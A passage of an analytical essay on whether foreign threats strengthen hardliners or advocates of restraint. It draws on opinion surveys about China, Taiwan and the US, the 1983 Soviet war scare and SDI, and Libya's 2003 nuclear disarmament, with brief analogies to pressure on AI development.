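Support for using force against Taiwan also varies between surveys. In the 2023 experiment, 58 percent of respondents supported an outright invasion. But China Pulse's *Chinese Public Ambivalent on Use of Force Against Taiwan* (2026) reports a survey from July and August 2025 in which 51 percent agreed that China should not use force to unify Taiwan under any circumstances, while 29 percent disagreed. The surveys used different questions and samples, so the gap does not prove that opinion changed, but it suggests that many people have no firm view, which gives leaders some room to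 choose their policy.

### Taiwan under real pressure

Chong, Huang and Wu (2023), in *'Stand up like a Taiwanese!'*, used telephone surveys from 2016, 2019 and 2020 to study how the public in Taiwan responded to real pressure that lasted for years. During this period Beijing restricted tourism and trade, persuaded several countries to drop diplomatic ties with Taipei, and flew more military aircraft near the island. One of its aims was to make Taiwan's government accept that the island is part of China.

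The researchers grouped people by whether they thought Taiwan should strengthen economic ties with China and whether they thought it should work more closely with the United States and Japan to counter China. Between 2016 and 2020, the share who supported only working more closely with the United States and Japan rose from 18.89 to 39.75 percent, while the share who supported only stronger economic ties with China fell from 48.51 to 31.72 percent.

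This looks like a backlash, although almost a third of respondents still preferred accommodation in 2020 and more than a fifth wanted closer ties with both sides. People who saw China as a greater threat were more likely to favour resisting it. Because these are ordinary surveys rather than experiments, other events could also explain the change. The researchers point to the Hong Kong protests of 2019 and 2020, and Beijing's crackdown there made its promises to Taiwan less credible.

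Chong and colleagues also conclude that Chinese pressure may discourage Taiwan from declaring formal independence while making unification less attractive. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a threat is more likely to stop a state from taking a new step than to make it give up something it already has. Threats against a technology programme would then be more likely to work early than late, although outsiders may find an early programme harder to detect.

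More recent polling still shows considerable willingness to resist. Taipei Times (2026) reported a survey in which 56.5 percent said they would "resist at all costs" if the United States sent forces to help, while about 35 percent said they would not. But people might not do in a war what they tell a pollster they would. IGCC's *Does Taiwan Have the Will to Defend Itself?* warns that respondents may exaggerate their willingness to fight because it sounds patriotic.

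### Threats that involve technology

*Public Opinion and National Security* (Singer 2024), an Oxford doctoral dissertation, is closer to the dispute over AI. It uses original surveys and natural experiments, in which real events divide people into groups that researchers can compare. One case concerned threats to Taiwan's semiconductor industry, which many Taiwanese call a "Silicon Shield" because the world's dependence on its chips may protect the island. Singer found that people became more willing to bear economic costs when they faced technological competition from an adversary.

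Another case was Israel after it introduced Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. Singer found that people still responded hawkishly to threats even though they were much better protected from physical harm. By analogy, a cyberattack that a laboratory blocked could still anger the public. But rockets frighten people in their homes, and Taiwan's chip industry is central to its economy. Most citizens have a much weaker connection to an AI company's largest training run, and they may never learn that anyone tried to disrupt it.

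### Whether a threat unites American parties

A threat could strengthen hardliners by uniting people who normally disagree. In September 2023, Yeung and Xu (2025), in *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?*, tested whether threats unite people this way, using 3,335 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans. Some read no warning, while the rest read one, attributed to the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts, that China was building a world-class military, stealing information and subsidising its companies.

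The researchers then asked about four policies: higher military spending, limits on scientific exchange with China, less trade with China, and financial support for American companies in strategic industries. Support rose in both parties, whoever delivered the warning. None of the 24 estimates by party, policy and messenger was negative. The gaps between the parties mostly stayed the same, except that the warning from Biden brought Democrats closer to Republicans on restricting scientific exchange.

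However, the researchers found no measurable decrease in hostility between Democrats and Republicans on any of four measures, including trust in the other party and willingness to have its supporters as friends or neighbours. Their study partly repeated a 2019 experiment in which a warning from Trump pushed the parties' views on China further apart. They think the results differ because the parties had since come to agree that China was a threat. They also discuss an experiment by Schwartz and Tierney (2024), who found that a more vivid warning could reduce partisan hostility if people also learned that leaders of both parties agreed about the danger.

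American advocates of restraint could therefore lose support in both parties while the usual party quarrels continue. These results may not apply to explicit threats, because respondents read about China's growing power in general, and no foreign government demanded anything from them. A Chinese threat to disable an American data centre might produce a stronger reaction or a different one.

### From public resolve to power inside a government

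Most of these studies measure what people say a few minutes after reading a paragraph, but anger that fades within hours will not change who runs a ministry. The worked example in the previous section depended on whether resentment outlasts the threat, which a single survey cannot show. The Taiwanese surveys cover four years, but the pressure continued throughout, so they do not show what happens after a threat ends.

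People surveyed in authoritarian countries may also hide their disapproval of the government. Random assignment removes some of the resulting error. If one in ten people who disapprove conceals it in every group, a true difference of 20 points between two groups would appear as 18. But if a story about a humiliating retreat makes people both angrier and more afraid to say so, the experiment could understate the story's effect by much more. Weiss and Dafoe considered in their appendix whether self-censorship had weakened their results.

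Even a perfect measure of public anger wouldn't show how much it matters to leaders. It clearly matters sometimes. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022 despite Beijing's warnings, many Chinese people complained that their military had responded too weakly. Yeung and Xu also cite research by Chu and Recchia (2022) on the British military presence in the South China Sea, which suggests that more hawkish public opinion can make political leaders' own views more hawkish.

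But governments can also stop the public from protesting. Weiss describes Chinese police intervening against a protest over the Philippines in 2012 and suppressing anti-Vietnamese demonstrations in 2014. In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013), she argues that the decision to allow or stifle such protests is informative because protests are risky for the government, but repressing them also hurts it. A protest outside an embassy may therefore show that the leadership has already decided to take a harder line, or at least wants foreigners to think it has.

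Leaders of democracies can resist provocation too. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet forces shot down an American plane and killed its pilot, an attack similar to the one in the East China Sea experiment. American commanders pressed President Kennedy to strike back. He offered Khrushchev a deal instead, and Khrushchev accepted it.

None of these experiments tested how people judge an official who recommends limits just after a foreign power has demanded them. Weiss and Dafoe came closest, finding that Chinese respondents approved more of restraint if their government linked it to future success, but there the government chose restraint without an adversary asking for it.

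## The Soviet Union under Reagan: the 1983 war scare and the reforms after 1985

Some Soviet archives, and more of those in Eastern Europe, opened after the Cold War, so historians can sometimes follow an argument inside the Soviet government over several years, which survey experiments cannot do. In 1983 relations between Moscow and Washington were probably at their worst since the Cuban Missile Crisis. Four years later President Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, the reformer who had led the Soviet Union since March 1985, signed a treaty abolishing their countries' intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Reagan's admirers credit his pressure for the change. Critics of this view think the pressure delayed it by helping those in Moscow who opposed a deal.

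Reagan pressed the Soviet Union with an arms build-up, hostile speeches, military exercises near its borders and research on missile defence, but he did not threaten to attack it if it kept building missiles. The nearest thing to a conditional threat was his "zero option" of November 1981, an offer to cancel NATO's planned deployment of new American missiles in Western Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled its own intermediate-range missiles. *Soviet-American and Soviet-Chinese Relations under Y.V. Andropov* points out that this suited Washington, because the Soviet missiles were already in place and the American ones were not.

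### Who gained and lost in Moscow in 1983

Soviet fear of a surprise attack predated Reagan's harshest speeches. In March 1981, two months after Reagan took office, Yuri Andropov, who then ran the KGB, told its officers in a secret speech not to miss Western preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018), a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, released the text. The effort to detect such preparations became known as Operation RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Soviet commanders also remembered the German invasion of 1941. According to Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Soviet experts on America still believed in 1985 that Jimmy Carter would have followed the same policies in a second term.

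RYAN gave the KGB an important new task, watching for signs of a coming war. In February 1983 headquarters told its stations abroad to monitor signs such as blood bank stocks and the activities of church leaders. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, recalled that stations had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. Leaders who depend on such reports will probably hear that the danger is growing whether or not it is.

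Andropov, who became Soviet leader in November 1982, is hard to classify. In his eulogy for his predecessor, Leonid Brezhnev, he called for better relations with the West. *The Diary of Anatoly S Chernyaev*, written by an analyst in the Communist Party's International Department, records that in 1983 Andropov asked for a better dialogue with the West and praised the few people who could "speak their language". Andropov named Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, and Georgy Arbatov, who ran the main Soviet institute for the study of America. Advocates of restraint therefore had some standing with him, despite his years at the KGB.

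On 8 March 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", in a speech that also called for the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons. On 23 March he announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", which aimed to shoot down ballistic missiles in flight. Soviet leaders immediately accused him of trying to take away their ability to retaliate after an American first strike.

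The Star Wars speech changed less inside the Soviet government than this reaction suggests. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Central Committee adviser on the defence industry. They include the weapons production commission's agenda for the third quarter of 1983, and none of its roughly twenty meetings dealt with the American plan. Advocates of restraint were also still winning some arguments. In August, five months after the speech, Andropov announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing anti-satellite weapons, and his government proposed a treaty banning weapons in space. Both moves were partly a response to an international campaign by scientists.

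American military exercises had a more direct effect. In April and May, three US carrier groups with forty ships rehearsed a war against Soviet forces in the Pacific, and navy aircraft made a mock bombing run over a Soviet-held island. Andropov responded by ordering forces to shoot to kill any aircraft that entered Soviet territory. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, and killed all 269 people on board. The head of KGB foreign intelligence told Erich Mielke, East Germany's minister of state security, that the Soviet authorities had been absolutely convinced it was a spy plane. Andropov's order may have made the mistake more likely.

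The Soviet military maintained that Washington had sent the airliner to spy, and Andropov repeated this in a public statement on 28 September. Western diplomats in Moscow called its tone "unexpectedly savage and blunt", according to a news report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* gave a more careful reading, noting that Andropov had said nobody could have illusions about the Reagan administration any longer, but had also promised that Soviet policy was not based on emotion and had not ruled out further study of Reagan's missile proposals. The White House reply called the statement deeply disappointing and demanded "deeds, not words" (Reagan Library, 1983).

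The generals gained most from this episode in public, since their account of the shooting became the official one. Arbatov and Zagladin had little chance to improve dialogue that autumn. But after defending the military to the world, the leadership quietly restrained it. On 24 November the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down a stray foreign aircraft again.

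The security services gained too. In October the authorities instructed regional party leaders and military districts to strengthen the borders and increase preventive work inside the country. American intelligence also received reports that officials at closed party meetings had read out a letter from Andropov, which warned that the motherland was in real danger and that relations with the United States would not improve. There is some evidence, though weak, that some citizens rallied behind the leadership. A report published by the Wilson Center (1983) quotes a steelworker who praised an Andropov speech for exposing American imperialism, but he was a party member talking to workmates in a police state, so he may not have said what he thought.

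In November West Germany's parliament approved the new American missiles and deployment began. The Soviet delegation walked out of the arms talks in Geneva. Soviet officials had spent years warning Western Europeans that the missiles would make them hostages, and had assured their own allies that the deployment would never happen. Moscow's own attempt at pressure had failed, and after the walkout there were no arms talks for over a year.

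### How frightened were Soviet leaders?

Shortly before the walkout, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. In the script, Soviet forces invaded West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO responded with nuclear strikes on Eastern European cities and then an all-out attack. During the exercise some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence general in Europe, advised against raising the American alert level in response.

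Perroots later thought that the two sides had narrowly escaped disaster, and a memorandum he wrote in January 1989 led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to investigate. The board interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. Jones, Blanton and Harper published its 1990 report in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015), after a twelve-year effort to get it released. The board found that the Soviets had flown more than 36 intelligence missions during the exercise, moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would fire them, and stopped other military flights from 4 to 10 November. It had "little doubt" that the Soviets were genuinely worried, and thought some of their forces had been preparing to pre-empt or respond to a NATO strike.

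Miles objects that the evidence for a near-war is mostly American, and that American intelligence files cannot establish what Soviet leaders believed. He used East German and Czechoslovak archives instead. East Germany's defence minister had told his party leader that the exercise would run as in previous years. Soviet officers listened to an hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear command network and expected to recognise a real order. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise script moved to nuclear weapons, when a disguised attack would have been most likely. The Politburo met on 15 November and discussed domestic matters. The board considered RYAN a major cause of Soviet alarm, but it was still a research project, and its analysts did not agree on a final list of 292 warning signs until 1986.

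Some Soviet documents suggest that the fear was real. Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov wrote in the party newspaper *Pravda* on 19 November 1983 that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from preparations for aggression. His article could have been propaganda, but a confidential article for officers in the General Staff's journal made the same point in February 1984, and there was less reason to mislead them. Interviews with Viktor Yesin, a general in the Soviet missile forces, give some support to both sides. He told one interviewer that nuclear units had been on combat alert while their commanders constantly monitored the exercise, and told another, without necessarily contradicting himself, that the commanders knew it was only an exercise.

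The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. The National Security Archive accepts that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch, and Miles accepts that Soviet leaders worried about American military superiority. The evidence seems to fit a government that was anxious about the next few years and took precautions, but did not expect an attack that week.

Sources disagree about who created the fear of war in 1983. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles 2021) argues that Soviet leaders manufactured much of the alarm to turn people against the new American missiles. It quotes Andrei Aleksandrov-Agentov, a top foreign policy aide: "we scared our own people." CIA analysts were less certain, according to a study first published by the National Security Archive (2025). They did not know how much of the scare reflected a real fear of war, or how far parts of the Soviet security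 apparatus had created or used it for their own ends. On either account, American policy gave Soviet hardliners material to use at home. If Miles is right, they would probably have found such material even under a milder American president.

### Reagan's softer tone

On 18 November 1983 Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone should tell them nobody in Washington intended to do it. He and Secretary of State George Shultz discussed setting up a small group of experts on the Soviet Union to open new channels. In January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech. A week later, officials prepared press guidance that stressed American strength but added that the Soviets had no reason "to be afraid or to refuse to negotiate" (Reagan Library, *Andropov's Pravda Interview*, 1984). According to the National Security Archive (2013), Reagan concluded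 after reading US intelligence on signs of Soviet alarm that "maybe they are scared of us", and wanted to meet Soviet leaders to find out.

Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, suggests that the war scare may have mattered most for its effect on Reagan. Even if he was wrong about how close war had been, his belief helped move him towards a steadier relationship with Moscow. But Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, said in 1988 that Reagan had thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or faking fear to intimidate him, and that he should ignore them in either case. Reagan's diary is better evidence because he wrote it at the time, but he could easily have held both views in different months.

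The new tone produced no quick result. Andropov's reply disappointed Washington, and he died in February 1984. In November, after the Americans accepted the Soviet demand to include space weapons, the two governments agreed to resume talks. Podvig found that Soviet positions on the main issues had hardly changed since 1983, so most of the change in position in 1984 came from Washington.

### Did the pressure produce Gorbachev?

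Admirers of Reagan, such as Peter Schweizer in *Victory*, argue that his strategy hastened the Soviet collapse. In this account, SDI confronted Soviet leaders with a technological race they could not afford, which forced them to make concessions. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue more carefully that the Soviet economy's long decline relative to the West made the Cold War increasingly expensive and strengthened the case for retreat. Their argument holds even if Reagan was not especially effective, because a stagnating economy would have struggled against a less confrontational rival too. Each new American weapon still made the problem harder to ignore.

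The historians Raymond Garthoff, Matthew Evangelista and Robert English doubt that Reagan's pressure caused the reforms, and give more weight to developments inside the Soviet Union, including the reformers' ideas. Arbatov agreed with them, as did Chernyaev, who became Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser in 1986. Both men knew the arguments in Moscow at first hand, but they were also reformers who would not have wanted to owe their success to Reagan.

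The choice of Gorbachev as leader fits the second account slightly better. Miles notes that Gorbachev's friendship with Andropov, which began in the 1970s, was a key factor in his rise, so his career was well under way before Reagan took office. When Andropov died in early 1984, just after the most hostile months of the decade, the Politburo chose Konstantin Chernenko, an elderly party official. If American pressure had been moving the Politburo towards a reformer, that would have been the obvious time to pick one. It turned to Gorbachev only when Chernenko died in March 1985, after the superpowers had agreed to resume talks. But in 1985 the members may mainly have wanted somebody healthy, since three leaders had died in less than two and a half years, and they did not know how far Gorbachev would go.

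Military spending is a harder test. The advisory board reported that Soviet procurement of military equipment rose by 5 to 10 percent in 1983, at the expense of civilian goods, and that some tractor factories switched to making tanks. If this is correct, the Soviet leadership first responded to pressure by giving the military more resources. That added to the economic strain, as Reagan's admirers would expect, but it also rewarded the institutions that reformers later had to fight.

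SDI added very little strain. Podvig found that most of the Soviet programmes supposedly created in response to it already existed, and that many of the others never got beyond paper studies. Soviet leaders worried about the overall cost of the military, but moving money to civilian uses did not become prominent in their internal discussions until about 1988, after they had made their main decisions about SDI. This evidence seriously weakens the claim that SDI bankrupted the Soviet Union, but leaves Brooks and Wohlforth's argument about long-term decline mostly intact.

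### What the defence industry did with Star Wars

A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that the United States was unlikely to deploy even prototypes of laser and other beam weapons before about 2000. The defence industry pressed for a large programme anyway. On 15 July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took power, the leadership approved two sets of projects, one for ground-based missile defence and one for space weapons. Designers added nearly every Soviet space project, including the Mir space station, to the second set, probably because an anti-SDI label made funding more secure.

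Some political and military leaders had serious doubts about missile defences but had no alternative to offer. Podvig argues that they got one only when arms talks with the Americans gained momentum after the Geneva summit of November 1985. The history of Skif, a planned laser weapon in orbit, supports him. The July 1985 decision sped up the project, and designers prepared a test spacecraft. In October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik and argued at length about testing weapons in space. In February 1987 officials cancelled the experiments that might have looked like weapons tests, and the Politburo approved the May launch only at the last moment. The spacecraft failed to reach orbit because of a software error, and work on its successor had stopped by September.

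Podvig concludes that SDI mainly emboldened people in Moscow who saw security as a confrontation and benefited from the arms race. Kataev's papers are good evidence of how weapons designers used SDI to obtain resources, but weaker evidence that it caused particular decisions. Podvig found no evidence directly linking SDI to the revival of Skif in 1984, and thinks the approaching first flights of a new heavy rocket were a more likely reason.

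### Hardliners who quoted each other

The Soviet defence industry's most reliable argument was that it needed whatever the Americans had. In November 1984, the government approved Kontakt, an anti-satellite missile for a fighter aircraft, two weeks after the second American test of a similar weapon. In 1985, talk in Washington of abandoning the limits in the SALT II arms treaty helped the industry get its larger programme approved by suggesting that arms control was collapsing anyway. In 1989 and 1990, the Soviet Foreign Ministry tried to cancel another anti-satellite system to improve its negotiating position. The industry replied that the country might need the weapon to destroy American missile-defence satellites, and the military put it into service in April 1991.

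American officials did much the same. Reagan presented SDI as an answer to the "awesome Soviet missile threat", and his government cited Soviet radars as violations of the treaty that limited missile defences. US intelligence analysts reasoned that Soviet defences would be most useful against American forces already damaged by a first strike. Soviet leaders applied the same reasoning to SDI and concluded that Reagan wanted the ability to strike first. As the spiral model predicts, hawks in each government treated the other's weapons as proof that they were right.

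Soviet propaganda also made real Soviet fear easier for Americans to dismiss. When British officials warned Washington about the Soviet reaction to Able Archer, some Americans suspected the British of using it to get Reagan to soften his language and delay deploying missiles in Europe. In December 1983 the CIA reported that Moscow was "playing up the 'war danger'", according to the National Security Archive. The analysts were partly right, but Americans who believed the alarm was only propaganda had no reason to worry about alarming Moscow further.

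### The missile treaty of 1987

At Reykjavik Gorbachev offered deep cuts in offensive weapons, then withdrew them when Reagan refused to limit SDI. On 28 February 1987 he announced he would negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately, and the two leaders signed a treaty on them in December with SDI still unrestricted. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, always felt the programme had helped end the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Gorbachev's offers at Reykjavik are probably the best evidence for this, since they suggest he would have given up a great deal to stop SDI.

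Podvig reads the same events differently. He thinks Soviet leaders wanted cuts in offensive weapons for their own reasons, and that SDI was an obstacle to those cuts. Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American missile defence. Engineers proposed cheap ones, such as rotating missiles so that a laser could not heat one spot, adding decoys, and attacking the defence's satellites. In Podvig's view, this gave the leadership enough confidence to stop insisting on limits to SDI. The timing is a difficulty for this view, because the Defence Council did not receive the finished plans until July 1987, months after Gorbachev had separated arms cuts from SDI. But some of the projects dated from 1984 or earlier, so he may already have known roughly what the plans would contain.

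The treaty closely resembled the zero option, and advocates of pressure can fairly claim it as a success. NATO carried out its threat to deploy the missiles, and Moscow eventually accepted terms it had rejected in 1981. But pressure from Western voters and allied governments had helped produce those terms. In *Beyond two-level games*, Knopf (1993) used the missile talks to revise Putnam's model. He added a third level for military allies and distinguished contacts between governments, contacts between private groups in different countries, and "cross-level" contacts between a private group in one country and the government of another. European protests against the missiles worked across levels by strengthening some positions in the Reagan administration's internal debates. Together with pressure from allied officials, they pushed Washington to propose the zero option. Of the 23 American officials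 Knopf interviewed about arms control, 17 brought up the missile talks or European pressure unprompted.

The threat to deploy therefore came with an offer that Moscow could accept later without working out a new compromise. The Soviets first responded to the deployment by walking out of the talks. The two sides reached an agreement four years later, under a different Soviet leader who had his own reasons to want one.

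## Libya in 2003 and Iran in 2013: pressure that helped advocates of restraint

Libya in 2003 and Iran in 2013 are hard to reconcile with the view that foreign pressure always strengthens hardliners. Muammar Qaddafi had ruled Libya since 1969 and had wanted a nuclear bomb for almost as long. On 19 December 2003, nine months after the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and admit inspectors. In June 2013 Iranians living under severe sanctions elected Hassan Rouhani, a former nuclear negotiator who promised to improve relations with the West, and by November Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme.

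Libya and Iran are not typical cases. In *Who "Won" Libya?*, Jentleson and Whytock call Libya the strongest success for coercive diplomacy since the Cuban Missile Crisis, and cite earlier case studies in which it succeeded only 32 percent of the time.

### From the Lockerbie bombing to the December announcement

American pressure on Libya failed at first. In April 1986 American aircraft bombed military sites and Qaddafi's family compound in retaliation for a Libyan-backed attack on a Berlin nightclub. Washington hoped the raid would provoke a coup. According to Jentleson and Whytock, it instead strengthened Qaddafi against his rivals in the government, and he used Libyans' distrust of outsiders to win some temporary popularity. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on the Libyan negotiations, adds that Qaddafi had wanted a nuclear bomb mainly for prestige, but the raid made him want one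 to deter the United States.

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, in Scotland, and killed 270 people. Britain and the United States charged two Libyan intelligence agents, and Libya refused to hand them over. The UN Security Council banned flights and arms sales to Libya in 1992, then froze Libyan funds abroad and restricted sales of oil equipment in 1993. Low oil prices and Qaddafi's mismanagement also hurt the economy. In 1993 it shrank by 30 percent and some officers attempted a coup. An Islamist insurgency followed.

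Libya's response was mixed. In 1992 it tentatively approached the United States through Gary Hart, a former American senator, but Washington refused to discuss anything until it had the suspects. In 1995 Qaddafi revived the nuclear programme. Two years later Libya ordered centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for reactor fuel or bombs, from the black-market network of A.Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment effort.

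By then support for the UN sanctions was weakening in Africa, the Arab world and Russia. In August 1998 Britain and the United States offered to suspend the sanctions if Libya sent the suspects to the Netherlands for trial under Scottish law. Qaddafi suspected a plot to overthrow him. He surrendered the men in April 1999, after UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and South African President Nelson Mandela assured him that nobody would use the trial to undermine his government.

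Secret talks with Britain and the United States began the next month. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, says Libya offered at the first meeting to end its weapons programmes. The Clinton administration wanted to settle Lockerbie first, partly because the victims' families insisted on it. But it made clear that America's own sanctions would stay until Libya also gave up the weapons. In August 2003, Libya settled the Lockerbie case by agreeing to pay the families $2.7 billion.

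Early in 2003, with war in Iraq approaching, Qaddafi's son Saif al-Islam told British intelligence that Libya was ready to discuss its weapons. Several meetings achieved little. In October the Americans and British intercepted the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, and removed five containers of centrifuge parts in the Italian port of Taranto. They privately told Libya's intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, about the seizure. Within two weeks Libya let in a technical team, though its officials still claimed to want only nuclear power. In November the negotiators gave Kusa a recording of Khan discussing the nuclear project with Matuq Matuq, the Libyan who ran it. During a second visit, in early December, the Libyans admitted they had wanted a bomb and handed over warhead designs.

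American soldiers then captured Saddam Hussein, and Qaddafi asked to postpone the announcement. British Prime Minister Tony Blair reassured him in a half-hour phone call, and Libya went ahead with the announcement.

### The Libyans who wanted an opening

The argument inside the Libyan government was much older than the Iraq war. In the mid-1990s a group of pragmatists, including the energy minister, Abdallah Salim al-Badri, called for economic reform and foreign investment. Hardliners wanted to keep defying the West. One of them, Abdessalam Jalloud, had once been Qaddafi's second-in-command and had tried to buy a nuclear weapon from China in 1970. Qaddafi stayed out of the dispute for a while, then sided with the pragmatists in 1998. "The fashion now is the free market and investments," he announced.

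Sanctions had given the pragmatists much of their case. Libya's oil industry ran on American equipment, and the head of the national oil company complained in 1999 that his staff were searching junkyards for parts. Jentleson and Whytock call such people "transmission belts" because their own interests lead them to pass foreign pressure on to the ruler, and call those whose interests lead them to block it "circuit breakers". The revolutionary committees, which policed dissent at home and supported radicals abroad, were circuit breakers in the 1980s. Qaddafi curbed them in the 1990s because their abuses were creating more opposition than they suppressed.

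The nuclear programme still had defenders. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of the programme who interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, writes in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* that they included the radical faction, groups in the military, and officials with a personal stake in the project, some of whom allegedly profited from the black-market deals. They feared that a compromise would leave the government exposed. Saif al-Islam and his allies replied that the government would be safer than ever without the programme. Abd al-Rahman Shalgham, the foreign minister, says he warned Qaddafi in 2000 that the programme would cause trouble. Libya's negotiators asked for secrecy in the final stages because they were worried about opposition at home.

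Advocates of restraint therefore already held important posts when the United States invaded Iraq. They had won the argument over economic policy five years earlier, but not the argument over the bomb. *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich, 2013) describes Qaddafi as improving relations with the West while keeping the weapons programme as insurance. Around the end of 2001, Libya paid Khan at least $100 million for a complete enrichment plant.

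### Fear, oil and promises

President George W. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney said that Libya disarmed because it was afraid. Cheney often pointed out that Qaddafi gave up his weapons five days after Saddam's capture. Shalgham's account gives some support to the idea that Libya acted out of fear. Cigar (2012), in *Libya's Nuclear Disarmament*, reports Shalgham's claim that the turning point came in 2001, when Bush warned Qaddafi through Algeria's president that he would destroy Libya's weapons if Qaddafi did not get rid of them.

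Libya's behaviour does not fit this very well. It expanded the programme after that message, and Saddam's capture nearly stopped a deal that was almost complete. MERIP's *Rogue Libya's Long Road* (2007) describes the whole settlement as largely unrelated to Iraq, which probably goes too far. Libya did offer to talk before the invasion, as supporters of this view stress, but by March 2003 everybody could see the invasion coming. They also stress Libya's offer of 1999, but Libya went on buying nuclear equipment after making it, and we know about the offer mainly from Indyk, who was defending the Clinton administration's record. A Libyan official could have wanted a deal for years and still found it much easier to persuade Qaddafi when an American army was on its way to Baghdad.

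Economic need explains why a faction wanted a deal, but it doesn't explain the timing well. Libya's economy was recovering by 2003. Its annual oil revenue had roughly doubled since 1998, and the UN sanctions had been suspended for four years. The remaining American sanctions still mattered, because Libya was producing about half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s and wanted American companies to repair its fields.

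*They Will Laugh at Us* argues that the missing element was a believable promise. Qaddafi thought that if he admitted to having a weapons programme, the United States would use the admission as grounds for war, as it seemed to be doing with Iraq. He told Shalgham that the Americans had "implicated Saddam Hussein" and wanted to do the same to Libya. He changed his mind partly because the Americans and British handled the seizure of the *BBC China* discreetly. John Bolton, a State Department hardliner who knew nothing of the talks, was planning a press conference to announce the seizure, but his superiors stopped him. Saif al-Islam later said that this discretion had convinced his father that London and Washington were acting in good faith.

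His testimony came afterwards, when he had reason to flatter his new partners, and according to the chapter there is little direct evidence of how Libya's leaders read these signals. But the Libyans asked for the same promise before the Lockerbie trial, during the secret talks, and in the last week. Jentleson and Whytock also consider it crucial that Washington had stopped trying to overthrow Qaddafi. The comparison with 1986 supports them. Libya had good reason to believe American threats in both periods, but the Reagan administration wanted Qaddafi gone, so no concession on weapons would have satisfied it.

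The programme was also easier to give up because it was weak. According to Al Majalla, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), called it a "programme in boxes", because the Libyans had not unpacked many of their purchases. Braut-Hegghammer describes projects that collapsed one after another, largely because the Libyan state was too weak to run them. However, Saif al-Islam and Matuq both told her that Libya had been about five years from a weapon. That was unrealistic, but if they believed it at the time, they thought they were giving up a great deal. Other officials told her that the programme had never been much of one and that Libya had made a good bargain.

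Each explanation seems to account for a different part of the decision. Sanctions created a group of officials who wanted a deal, the Iraq war and the seizure of the ship made delay look dangerous, and the promise not to overthrow Qaddafi allowed him to agree. The threat of force helped the advocates of restraint in Libya, but they were already in office and had something to offer him in return.

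### How Qaddafi's fall changed the lesson

American and British leaders wanted other governments to copy Libya, and for a few years Qaddafi recommended it too. But Libyan officials told Braut-Hegghammer in 2005 and 2006 that they felt cheated and humiliated, because the economic benefits were small and the world assumed they had acted out of fear. They had asked for a security guarantee, and Washington had not given them one. Britain and Libya signed a letter in 2006 promising not to use force against each other.

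In March 2011, during an uprising against Qaddafi, the United States, Britain and their allies began bombing his forces. Rebels killed him in October. *They Will Laugh at Us* reviews the memoirs of American officials who debated the intervention and finds that the 2003 bargain hardly came up. Barack Obama recalled that a few younger staff members worried that attacking Libya might convince countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons, but the discussion moved on. Yet according to Saif al-Islam, one of his father's hardest considerations in 2003 had been the risk that disarming would make it easier for the West to support a popular revolt against him.

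Cigar collected the reactions abroad. A North Korean spokesman said that the Americans had used "sweet words" to disarm Libya and then swallowed it by force. Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Qaddafi for loading his nuclear equipment onto a ship in return for promises, which Khamenei compared to sweets given to a child. Saif al-Islam told Russian television that Libya's experience was "a good lesson for anybody".

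None of this proves that Libya's fate changed any government's policy. North Korea had tested its first bomb in 2006, Khamenei had been refusing to stop enrichment for years, and much of Cigar's evidence comes from newspaper commentary. An American diplomat who took part in the talks in Tripoli argues in Manara Magazine (2026) that Khamenei misread the Libyan case. Even if he did, that would not have helped an Iranian official who wanted a deal in 2011, because hardliners could point to a ruler who had disarmed, received Western leaders, and died after a Western bombing campaign. Common Dreams (2013) reported that Iranian hardliners were using this argument against nuclear concessions before talks in Almaty, Kazakhstan, in April 2013.

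### Sanctions and Rouhani's election

Two months later Iran elected Rouhani. As chief nuclear negotiator from 2003 to 2005, he had agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment. In 2005 Iran offered to resume it on a limited scale under inspection, but the Europeans, with strong American encouragement, wanted no enrichment. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad won the presidency that summer, and Iran restarted the work it had suspended. That year Jentleson and Whytock doubted that any form of coercive diplomacy would succeed with Iran while oil prices were high. But they noted unemployment and middle-class discontent, and suggested that Ahmadinejad's appeal might fade if living standards did not improve.

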